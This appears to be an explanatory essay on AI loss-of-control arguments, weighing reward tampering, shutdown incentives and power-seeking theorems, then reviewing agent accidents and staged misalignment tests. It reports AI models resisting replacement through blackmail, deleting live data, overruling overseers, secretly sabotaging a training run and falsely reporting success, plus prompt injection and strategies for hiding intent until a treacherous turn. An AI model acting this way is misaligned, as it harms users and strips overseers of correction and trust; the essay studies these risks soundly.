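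*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a formal version of the argument. Michael Cohen is also one of Bengio's co-authors on the 2025 paper, so the two works are not independent. The 2022 paper analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Suppose a manager types a score for the agent's work into a computer every evening. After a year, everything the agent has observed fits two explanations: good work brings reward, or a high number in the computer does. The agent could tell them apart only by changing the number without doing the work, and the reward would then arrive, because the number is the reward. No observation can therefore refute the second explanation, and an agent that acts on it has reason to interfere with the score.

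Tampering alone would not be enough, because the people in charge might notice and undo it. To keep receiving the maximum reward for as long as possible, the agent would need to secure its computer, electricity and spare parts against them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying such an agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

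Whether an agent would tamper with its reward depends largely on whether it pursues reward at all. The agent in the coin game had learned to run to the end of the level, so a hacked score would have been of no use to it. Goal misgeneralisation can therefore make reward tampering less likely. Bengio and colleagues classify tampering as a kind of misgeneralisation, but they also argue that an agent with a deep enough understanding of its training would be right to conclude that the number in memory was what counted. That is true if the agent aims to maximise reward, but it doesn't show that training produces agents with that aim. The overall argument requires only one of these failures to occur, but it would be a mistake to assume that each makes the other more likely.

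*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses how the design of an agent's training objective creates or removes the incentive to tamper with its reward. Developers could build an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function. A plan to install a function that always returns the maximum would then score badly, because the work would not get done. Cohen and colleagues discuss several other remedies, such as making the agent care only about rewards in the near future (myopia), but have concerns about all of them.

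### Why staying switched on helps

The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Survival is an instrumental goal, useful for the sake of some other goal, and so are money and computing power. Nobody has to program such goals in. They can follow from the quantity that reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise, which is the expected discounted reward:

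E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward the agent receives now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a delay reduces the value of a reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth about nine-tenths. E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The formula has no term for survival, but if someone switches the agent off, every reward from then on is zero.

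Suppose an agent earns 1 point a day for 100 days, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will shut it down after day 10. We ignore discounting for now (γ = 1). If the agent leaves its off switch alone, it is certain of the first 10 points and has an 80% chance of the other 90, so it expects 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82. If it disables the switch, and doing so takes 5 points' worth of effort, it gets 100 − 5 = 95. If the job lasted only 12 days, the agent would lose just 2 points in a shutdown, so disabling the switch would not be worth the effort.

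| Length of job | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 11.6 | 7 |
| 35 days | 30 | 30 |
| 100 days | 82 | 95 |

Disabling the switch is worthwhile only on jobs longer than 35 days. The daily reward, the risk and the points given up to disable the switch are the same in every row, so the incentive depends entirely on how far ahead the agent has points to lose. The incentive weakens if the agent discounts future points. On the 100-day job, at γ = 0.95, disabling the switch saves future points worth only about 2.4 today, less than the 5 the agent gives up. At γ = 0.99, it saves almost 11. An agent that discounts the future heavily has little reason to resist shutdown, but it is also of little use for a long project. METR's time horizon measures the length of task an agent can complete rather than how much it values later results, but an agent that can run a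 three-month project has to give some weight to results three months away.

The example makes the choice look easier than it would be. It assumes that only points count, that the agent knows the odds, and that disabling the switch always works and is never punished. Developers can change all of these. Disabling the switch gains the agent 13 points on the 100-day job, so a penalty of more than 13 points would remove the advantage. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown with no points, a failure rate above 13% would also be enough to deter it. Or developers could credit the agent with the 90 points it would lose by being shut down, which would give it 100 points for leaving the switch alone. Too large a credit, though, would give it a reason to get itself shut down. Bengio and colleagues note that a reliable shutdown button has proved difficult to engineer.

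### What changes as agents become more capable

Deterrence works only as long as people can catch the agent. A more capable agent could bring its chance of failure below 13%, and until then its best course would be to behave well and hide its intentions. Bengio and colleagues compare this to preparing a coup, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the moment when the agent stops pretending the "treacherous turn". If agents did behave like this, good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety, because an agent hiding its intentions would act the same as an obedient one.

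Imperfect goals also become more dangerous as agents become more capable. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. In one story, probably untrue, a nail factory with a quota for the number of nails made masses of tiny, useless ones, then made a few enormous ones when officials switched the quota to weight. Suppose that one plan in a thousand exploits a loophole and scores higher than any legitimate plan. An agent that compares 10 plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 plans, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. This calculation assumes that the scoring stays the same while the agent improves. Developers can also use better AI to find loopholes, so the danger grows only if their scoring fails to keep up.

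People with conflicting goals often make deals, and Bengio and colleagues consider whether people could make one with a misaligned agent. They think such deals usually depend on a balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each can destroy the other, and a predator that hunts its prey to extinction loses its food. An agent that needed human workers to run power stations would have a similar reason to cooperate, but only until robots could replace them. Bengio and colleagues think an invasive species is a better comparison than a predator, because companies design AI to do what people do. When such a species has a large advantage, the native one may lose most of its territory or die out.

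People keep agreements partly because of laws, reputations and some concern for each other, not just because of power, and in a world with many AI systems, some might help to enforce a bargain. Bengio and colleagues reply that attackers may have too great an advantage. If a rogue system released a lethal virus, friendly systems might design a vaccine quickly, but testing and manufacturing it could still take months. The reply is plausible for biological weapons, but for most other kinds of conflict, nobody knows whether AI would help attack or defence more.

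### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The shutdown example starts with a particular goal, earning points every day. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove something much more general, that most possible goals give an agent reason to seek power. They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of a finite number of states. The agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward function gives each state a number. They define the agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve different goals from there:

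POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, and E averages this over a range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent cannot affect. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward is there. If the agent can choose between two places to stay, POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

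The main proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the left path at a fork leads to one place to stay and the right path leads to two. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the reward on the left with one of those on the right makes right better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, but some that favour right have no partner that favours left. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour the path with more options.

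In these worlds, an agent that has been shut down usually can't go anywhere else. If the agent could instead stay in any of 999 other places, and the rewards were independent random numbers, shutdown would be the best outcome for one reward function in a thousand. Turner and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions, even those unlike the game's normal score, favour staying alive because a dead player can't reach any other outcome.

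*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) acknowledges that its proofs cover only agents that choose perfectly in small, fully visible worlds, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and see only part of a much larger world. It conjectures, but does not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at other people's expense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to a wide range of imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them from one outcome to another. Both papers describe what happens under most possible goals, which may not apply to the goals developers choose, since developers do not choose at random.

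### Would an agent with random goals seek power?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, and imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. He first objects that people confuse what would be useful to have with what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. If all Sia wanted was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world first would only delay the delivery.

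Gallow then proves that when Sia has two options with different expected consequences, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. With three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose actions with predictable results, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that leave her more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the popular thesis is "mostly false".

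Gallow shows that the preference for more choices, though it resembles Turner's result, can lead an agent away from survival. Suppose Sia can choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, because only that option leads to more choices. All else equal, if Sia has random desires and sticks to the plan she picks, she will probably pull the trigger. In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow adds that plans to gain power are more numerous but also less predictable, so two of the biases he identifies work against each other, and he does not know which is stronger.

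His finding about desires is less reassuring. If Sia tends to preserve her desires, she may well resist people who want to switch her off to change them, which developers would need to do after a mistake in training. Other philosophers dispute this. Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality in choosing means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin raises a more basic objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that such arguments need an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts can support the alarming conclusions.

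In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that an agent that wants some power won't necessarily try to take all of it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He finds that none of the theorems he examines supports fears of a catastrophe, which would require showing that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An early theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, for example, shows that an agent will strip resources from any region it doesn't care about if it can use them elsewhere. Thorstad agrees but finds this unsurprising, since he doesn't care about coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. In the model, the designers decide how much the agent cares about the region where people live, and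 they would presumably make it care a lot.

He also objects to Turner's way of counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep in different ways. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but then developers could make agents harmless just by offering them a Dreamland. Or they could reply that no sensible agent would treat thousands of ways to count sheep as thousands of valuable options. In that case, we can learn little from the number of states, and the agent's choice depends on what it values.

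I think the second reply is the right one, and it costs the theorems most of their force as predictions about real systems.

The shutdown example avoids this weakness because it doesn't average over goals. An agent with a long job to finish gets nothing done in Dreamland or while switched off, so it has a reason to avoid both. But disabling a switch is far less drastic than disempowering humanity, and the example doesn't show that one would lead to the other.

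Thorstad doubts that a very capable agent would try. The proofs model an agent that is clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to weigh the reasons against doing so. Existing systems already reproduce many human moral judgments, and he wants an argument for why more advanced ones would ignore them. A person who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her, but a decent person is unlikely to do something immoral just because most of the options are. Bengio and colleagues would answer that an agent may know that people disapprove of its plan and carry it out anyway, because the plan still earns the most reward. That is possible, but it depends on their earlier premises about how training goes wrong, and the theorems don't support those premises.

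The most careful defence of the thesis comes from Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He notes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly find that the thesis lacks support and do not claim to refute it. Using more general assumptions than Turner's, he concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this often fails to predict what an agent will do. Many choices give an agent more power in one respect and less in another, and nobody can say which option gives it more power overall without knowing its goals. The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. An option that lets it bring about any outcome is at least as good as every alternative, whatever it wants. If Tarsney is right, the thesis is of little use in predicting how a coding agent will choose between two ordinary plans, but much more useful in predicting the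 behaviour of a superintelligence that could realistically take control. He leaves open how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, because it is unclear how hard alignment will be.

### Does the argument treat machines as people?

Yann LeCun and others have suggested that fears of power-hungry AI come from projecting human drives onto machines. Bengio answers that saying an AI "wants" something is like saying a plant seeks sunlight. The word is shorthand for a mechanism, and his argument does not depend on the system having experiences. The shutdown example supports him, since 95 is more than 82 whether or not the agent feels anything about being switched off.

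Calling talk of an agent's goals shorthand only partly answers the objection, because shorthand is useful only if it predicts behavior. Saying that a plant "seeks" sunlight doesn't imply that it would lie to get it. Treating an AI agent as a rational planner that would deceive its developers and wait for its chance assumes much more than saying it repeats what earned rewards. Only watching how agents behave can settle whether that description fits. Bengio and colleagues advise readers to put themselves in the AI's shoes, which is a good way to come up with hypotheses but also invites the error LeCun has in mind, projecting human motives onto machines. Gallow finds the same error in one argument that a superintelligence would seek power, which assumes that gaining resources would cost it little. A cost is something an agent doesn't want, so that assumption already includes a guess about the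 superintelligence's desires.

### The appeal to precaution

Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know how likely a loss of control is. They argue that the precautionary principle should apply because such a loss could lead to human extinction and nobody has shown the scenarios to be impossible. Under that principle, people should evaluate such a risk carefully before they take it, and avoid experiments that could end in catastrophe. In his talk, Bengio compares AI with geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate. Scientists hold back from it because their models are not good enough to show that it would do more good than harm.

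A severe enough harm can justify caution even when it is unlikely. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Aviation regulators keep the risk of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a superintelligent agent. The precautionary principle is meant for cases like this, where the probability can't be estimated reliably.

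Almost any technology has some disastrous scenario that nobody can rule out, so the precautionary principle needs a test of which scenarios are plausible enough to act on. Surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10% are better support, although these are opinions rather than measurements. The arguments about faulty goals and long horizons also help, because they describe specific failures that developers can look for. They make a stronger case for testing agents before giving them long tasks and wide access than for any particular estimate of the risk of extinction. Delay could also do harm, if capable AI would have cured diseases in the meantime, and a principle that considers only the dangers of acting can't be used to decide how much delay is justified.

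## Why do some researchers oppose full autonomy even in today's systems?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, argue that the more control people give up to a system, the more risk they run. They see no clear benefit in giving up all control. Their argument would still hold if AI never got any smarter, whereas the argument about losing control is mainly about agents far more capable than today's.

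### Five levels of control

Mitchell and colleagues grade systems by how much the model determines what a program does. They adapted their scale from a guide to Hugging Face's software for building agents. The examples below are set in an imaginary shop that uses a language model to handle customer emails.

| Level | What the model determines | Example | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Summarises a complaint for an employee | People control everything |
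| Router | Which of several fixed paths to take | Sends the email to refunds or repairs | People write the paths, and the model picks one |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what details | Chooses the refund function and fills in the amount | People decide what the functions do, and the model decides how to use them |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Looks up the order, pays the refund, writes to the customer and closes the case | People decide which functions exist, and the model does the rest |
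| Fully autonomous agent | What code to write and run | Writes a program that corrects hundreds of orders in the database, and runs it | The system controls everything |

The step to the final level matters most to their argument. At the first four levels, developers write every function the model can use, so they can leave out dangerous ones. At the final level, the model can run its own code, so it can write the functions they left out.

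It is not entirely clear which systems belong at the top of the scale. The table counts any model that creates and executes new code, which would include the coding agents that millions of people already use. But elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent confined to an isolated computer would not qualify. The scale also leaves out affordances, the actions available to a system. A router that chooses between holding and firing a missile ranks three levels below a coding agent on an isolated computer, though it is obviously more dangerous.

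### Weighing benefits and risks

To find out what people hope for and fear from agents, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles. They sorted these into 14 values, such as efficiency, privacy and safety, and considered how greater autonomy affects each. Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. More autonomy could help or harm other values. For instance, an accurate agent saves more time the more it does alone, but tracing a chain of its mistakes can take longer than doing the job by hand. For privacy, safety and security, they think more autonomy only increases the risk.

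One concern among these researchers is that factual errors become riskier as systems gain autonomy. When a simple processor gets a fact wrong, a person can check it before anything happens. A multi-step agent may base its next several actions on the same error, which makes the error harder to find, and a fully autonomous agent may act on a situation that doesn't exist.

These ratings are the authors' judgments. They did not measure how often systems at each level cause harm, so the analysis is more useful as a list of possible harms than as evidence of how often they occur. The ratings are also not always consistent. According to the main text, autonomy could help or harm equity, but an appendix lists equity among the values for which the risk increases. The entries for full autonomy are too absolute. One entry is "no way to verify or establish trustworthiness", but people can test a code-writing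 agent and read a record of everything it ran.

### How harmless steps combine

Mitchell and colleagues worry most about safety. They argue that because an agent's actions are hard to predict, operations that each look safe can combine in harmful ways. An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, is a good example. Live Science's article on the accident, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, relies largely on the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane.

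On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software in which mistakes should not affect customers. It had a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting some stored data. In an unrelated file it found a digital key to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and used it to send the delete command. The data turned out to belong to the live database, and the command erased it and its backups in nine seconds. Customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

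Programmers search files, use keys and clear out test data every day. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the company's system received a valid key and command and responded as it would to any automated script. Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, but they did not stop it. Railway later recovered the data.

The accident supports the warning about combined steps, but fixing the problem did not require less autonomy. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a storage deletion, and Railway (2026) now allows the same when a program sends the command. William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, was also able to undo a deletion. He asked Claude to renumber some pages in the autumn of 2026, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he recovered from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes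 law professor's entire syllabus*.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Among the reports that made clear whether victims could recover what they had lost, 40% described permanent losses. The reports can't show how common such accidents are, because nobody files one when an agent works properly, but they do help explain why written rules are such weak protection. In 56 reports, the agent failed to follow explicit instructions. Often it ignored them, but in 28 cases the software had removed them from the text the model reads while shortening a long session to make room. A model that was better at following instructions would not solve that problem, because the instructions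 would still be missing.

### Privacy, security and misplaced trust

An agent that arranges dinner with a friend needs a calendar and a contact list, and will do better with access to messages. Each source reveals a little, but together they show whom a person meets and why. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people will hand over such data for convenience, and that an agent with access to both private conversations and social media accounts could post the conversations on social media.

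Security is a separate problem because the agent's user may have done nothing wrong. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a web page for an agent to read, a technique called prompt injection. In 21 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents followed commands planted in places such as project files and web pages. Some leaked secrets, and others gave the attacker lasting access to the user's computer. Full autonomy makes these attacks harder to guard against. Developers can block a multi-step agent from contacting strangers, but an agent that writes its own code may find a route they did not think of.

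Trust makes the other risks worse, because people are more likely to believe a system's mistakes if it has usually been right. An agent's own report is a poor safeguard. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on after causing damage as if nothing had happened. In another 11%, it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. Someone who read only the agent's closing message would not learn of the damage in either case.

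### An earlier warning about slower harms

Most of these accidents came to light quickly. Two years before Mitchell's paper, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, drew attention to damage that might take years to show. They described four characteristics that give a system more agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** people give it a goal without saying how to reach it.
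- **Directness of impact:** it affects the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the researcher chooses the search terms, decides which papers matter and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and the researcher may never learn which papers it left out. Autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, and they don't consider it enough for agency. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but do only what the factory's designers planned.

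Chan and colleagues feared that many small decisions, each too minor for anyone to object to, could add up to serious harm. They cited evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have pushed up housing costs across the United States. That algorithm had little agency by their own standard, though, so it better illustrates the danger of everyone using the same system. They also expected institutions to hand over important functions one at a time, because each institution would save money and none would see the loss of collective control as its own problem. People might lose power altogether, or power might become concentrated among those who build and own the systems. They suggested that society could ban systems above a set level of agency from sectors such as energy, finance, health care and the military.

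In 2023, some researchers who warned about agents still had to argue that agents were coming. They predicted that companies would overcome the technical barriers or ignore them under pressure to deploy, and agents have since spread much as they expected. It is harder to check whether agents have harmed collective control, because such harms would build up gradually and have many other possible causes.

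### Driverless cars as a counterexample

Giving up more human control does not always increase risk. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in the same places. From 2021 to 2024, the robotaxis drove about 50 million miles without a driver and had 64 crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. That is about 1.3 per million miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers. The robotaxis' rate of crashes that caused injuries was 81% lower.

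According to Waymo's own figures, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries over about 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026 than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 47 fewer crashes, or about three instead of fifty.

These results are somewhat uncertain. The IIHS researchers had to judge from written reports which minor crashes a person would have reported. Waymo's advantage was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where it had driven much less, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. No other company has disclosed its driverless mileage, so nobody can compare their cars' safety with Waymo's. Still, the evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers is strong, and it contradicts any general rule that giving up control increases risk.

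Waymo's example does less to weaken the objection to fully autonomous agents. A Waymo car doesn't write new functions for itself, so it would fall below the top of Mitchell's scale. The characteristics Chan and colleagues listed also help explain why it can be safe. Its impact is very direct, but the passenger sets the destination, traffic law limits how the car gets there, and the trip is over within the hour. The project also began in 2009, eleven years before the public could ride in a driverless car. Coding agents went from AutoGPT to millions of users in about three years, and nobody publishes how many accidents they cause per million tasks.

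Partly automated cars are a harder case for Mitchell and colleagues, who prefer systems that keep people in partial control. Many new cars can steer and brake but require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. IIHS warns that this is monotonous enough to wear down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. It gives no crash rate for such cars, so its figures can't show whether they are more dangerous than driverless ones. But the same problem has appeared, and been measured, among people who supervise coding agents.

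### When people stop reading what they approve

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked for permission before running a command that might do harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably harmless. The company therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

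Testers refused dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a second AI system judges each command, blocked 89%.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The table is calculated from Anthropic's totals. Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated check would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did, so an agent under the check would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before more got through than under the testers.

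Anthropic sells the product and had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own files. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the automated check (2.4%). But an AI model graded the sessions, and users may have chosen different settings for different kinds of work. People would have to be several times more attentive in real life than in the experiment to close the gap it found.

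Even an attentive person may lack the information needed to judge an agent's action. If someone had asked Crane to approve the deletion at PocketOS, he might have seen a command to remove a piece of storage during work on a test system, with no sign that the live database depended on it. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an ordinary-looking command to build a program also runs hidden code that reads the user's SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

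*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the job. A long record of approvals therefore does not show that they have come to trust the agent. Software that learns from past approvals when to stop requesting permission could count approvals given out of fatigue as consent.

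### What partial autonomy would have to mean

Mitchell and colleagues respond to two views that oppose their own. The first is that levels of agent don't need to be distinguished, and they reply that failing to distinguish them has caused much of the confusion about what agents are. The second is that full autonomy is worth having. Its supporters hope it would teach us about human intelligence or make up for human error. Some also hope that artificial general intelligence, AI that could do almost any mental task, would help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, and at least one philosopher holds that such a system would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over any artificial general intelligence that is built.

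This doesn't answer the point about human error, which Waymo's record suggests is serious. The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own appendix, which lists complete automation of complex processes and possible environmental breakthroughs as benefits. Its authors may well think the risks outweigh these benefits, but that is a weaker claim.

Some researchers who oppose full autonomy argue for human control by citing a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The computers could not launch anything and wrote no code, so the example mainly shows the value of keeping a person between a machine and an irreversible act. The officers were useful because they had other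 instruments to consult and every reason to take the question seriously, while a programmer facing a fiftieth permission request usually has neither.

Partial autonomy therefore looks more promising if people make fewer, better-informed decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions as alternatives to constant approval. It also cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising it differently rather than less. Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

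Zhong and colleagues tested another approach, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can work without interruption, inspect the effects of each command and undo its own mistakes. They gave an agent 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it assumed the damage was part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes.

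## What have agents done when left to act?

The agent that erased PocketOS's data misjudged what it was deleting. Other agents have lied, made threats or broken into computers after acknowledging in their written reasoning that doing so would cause harm or break their instructions. The best-known early examples come from experiments with invented companies, where nobody could get hurt. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models did similar things to real organisations and people.

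### Blackmail at an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic tested its flagship model, Claude Opus 4, in a job at a fictional company, with access to the company's email. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers had left the model only two real options, to accept being replaced or to threaten to reveal the affair, and in most runs it made the threat.

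Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in this and other scenarios. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Models also helped with corporate espionage when they could not reach their assigned goal honestly. In the most extreme scenario, an executive's life was in danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would bring help. Most models took actions that led to the executive's death when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's plans.

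Anthropic called that last scenario "extremely contrived" and said it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. In a real job, an agent could usually object, ask someone or try another approach. The researchers measured the 96% rate after removing every decent alternative, so it is a poor estimate of how often an agent in an office would blackmail anyone. But the experiment showed that a model can refuse harmful requests from users and still do harm on its own initiative.

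According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic's Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have not blackmailed anyone in testing and have perfect scores on this set of scenarios. Haiku 4.5's score means less than it seems to, because Anthropic trained both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble the test, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Teaching Claude Why*. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

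Other kinds of training carried over better. In experiments on an older model, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI resisted, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well, even though the model had no tools and faced no dilemma itself.

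### Newer models in staged tests

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, an agent works for a research team at an AI company, and the team is about to remove the internal features linked to introspection from a model. The agent's files show that it has objected twice, and that the project leader has overruled it and restricted where it can post. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a key file with zeros, so the training ran for three hours and removed nothing. It then reported success, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked whether the training had used the approved file.

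The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid theirs in 200 runs, but they often interfered openly, such as by putting the job on hold and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in three. An open intervention is much less dangerous than a hidden one because people can reverse it in minutes, but the agent has still overruled the people in charge of it.

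These figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the models, because the researchers refined the scenario by trial and error, mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A different scenario might have drawn the same behavior from a different model. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

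In another scenario, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company. In one run, it sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and later deleted the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder. In another, it detected that something was wrong, passed facts from the founder's files to the lawyer, and warned investors after the founder had told it to stop. Training a model to obey more would make the first failure more likely, and training it to act on its own moral judgement would do the same for the second.

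### Whose approval does a model work for?

The argument about reward tampering depends on whether training produces agents that aim at reward. Good behaviour can't show whether it does, because a model that tries to get high marks from its grader, the program that scores its work, acts exactly like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement learning run. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and in the other set these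 preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often the copies broke that promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

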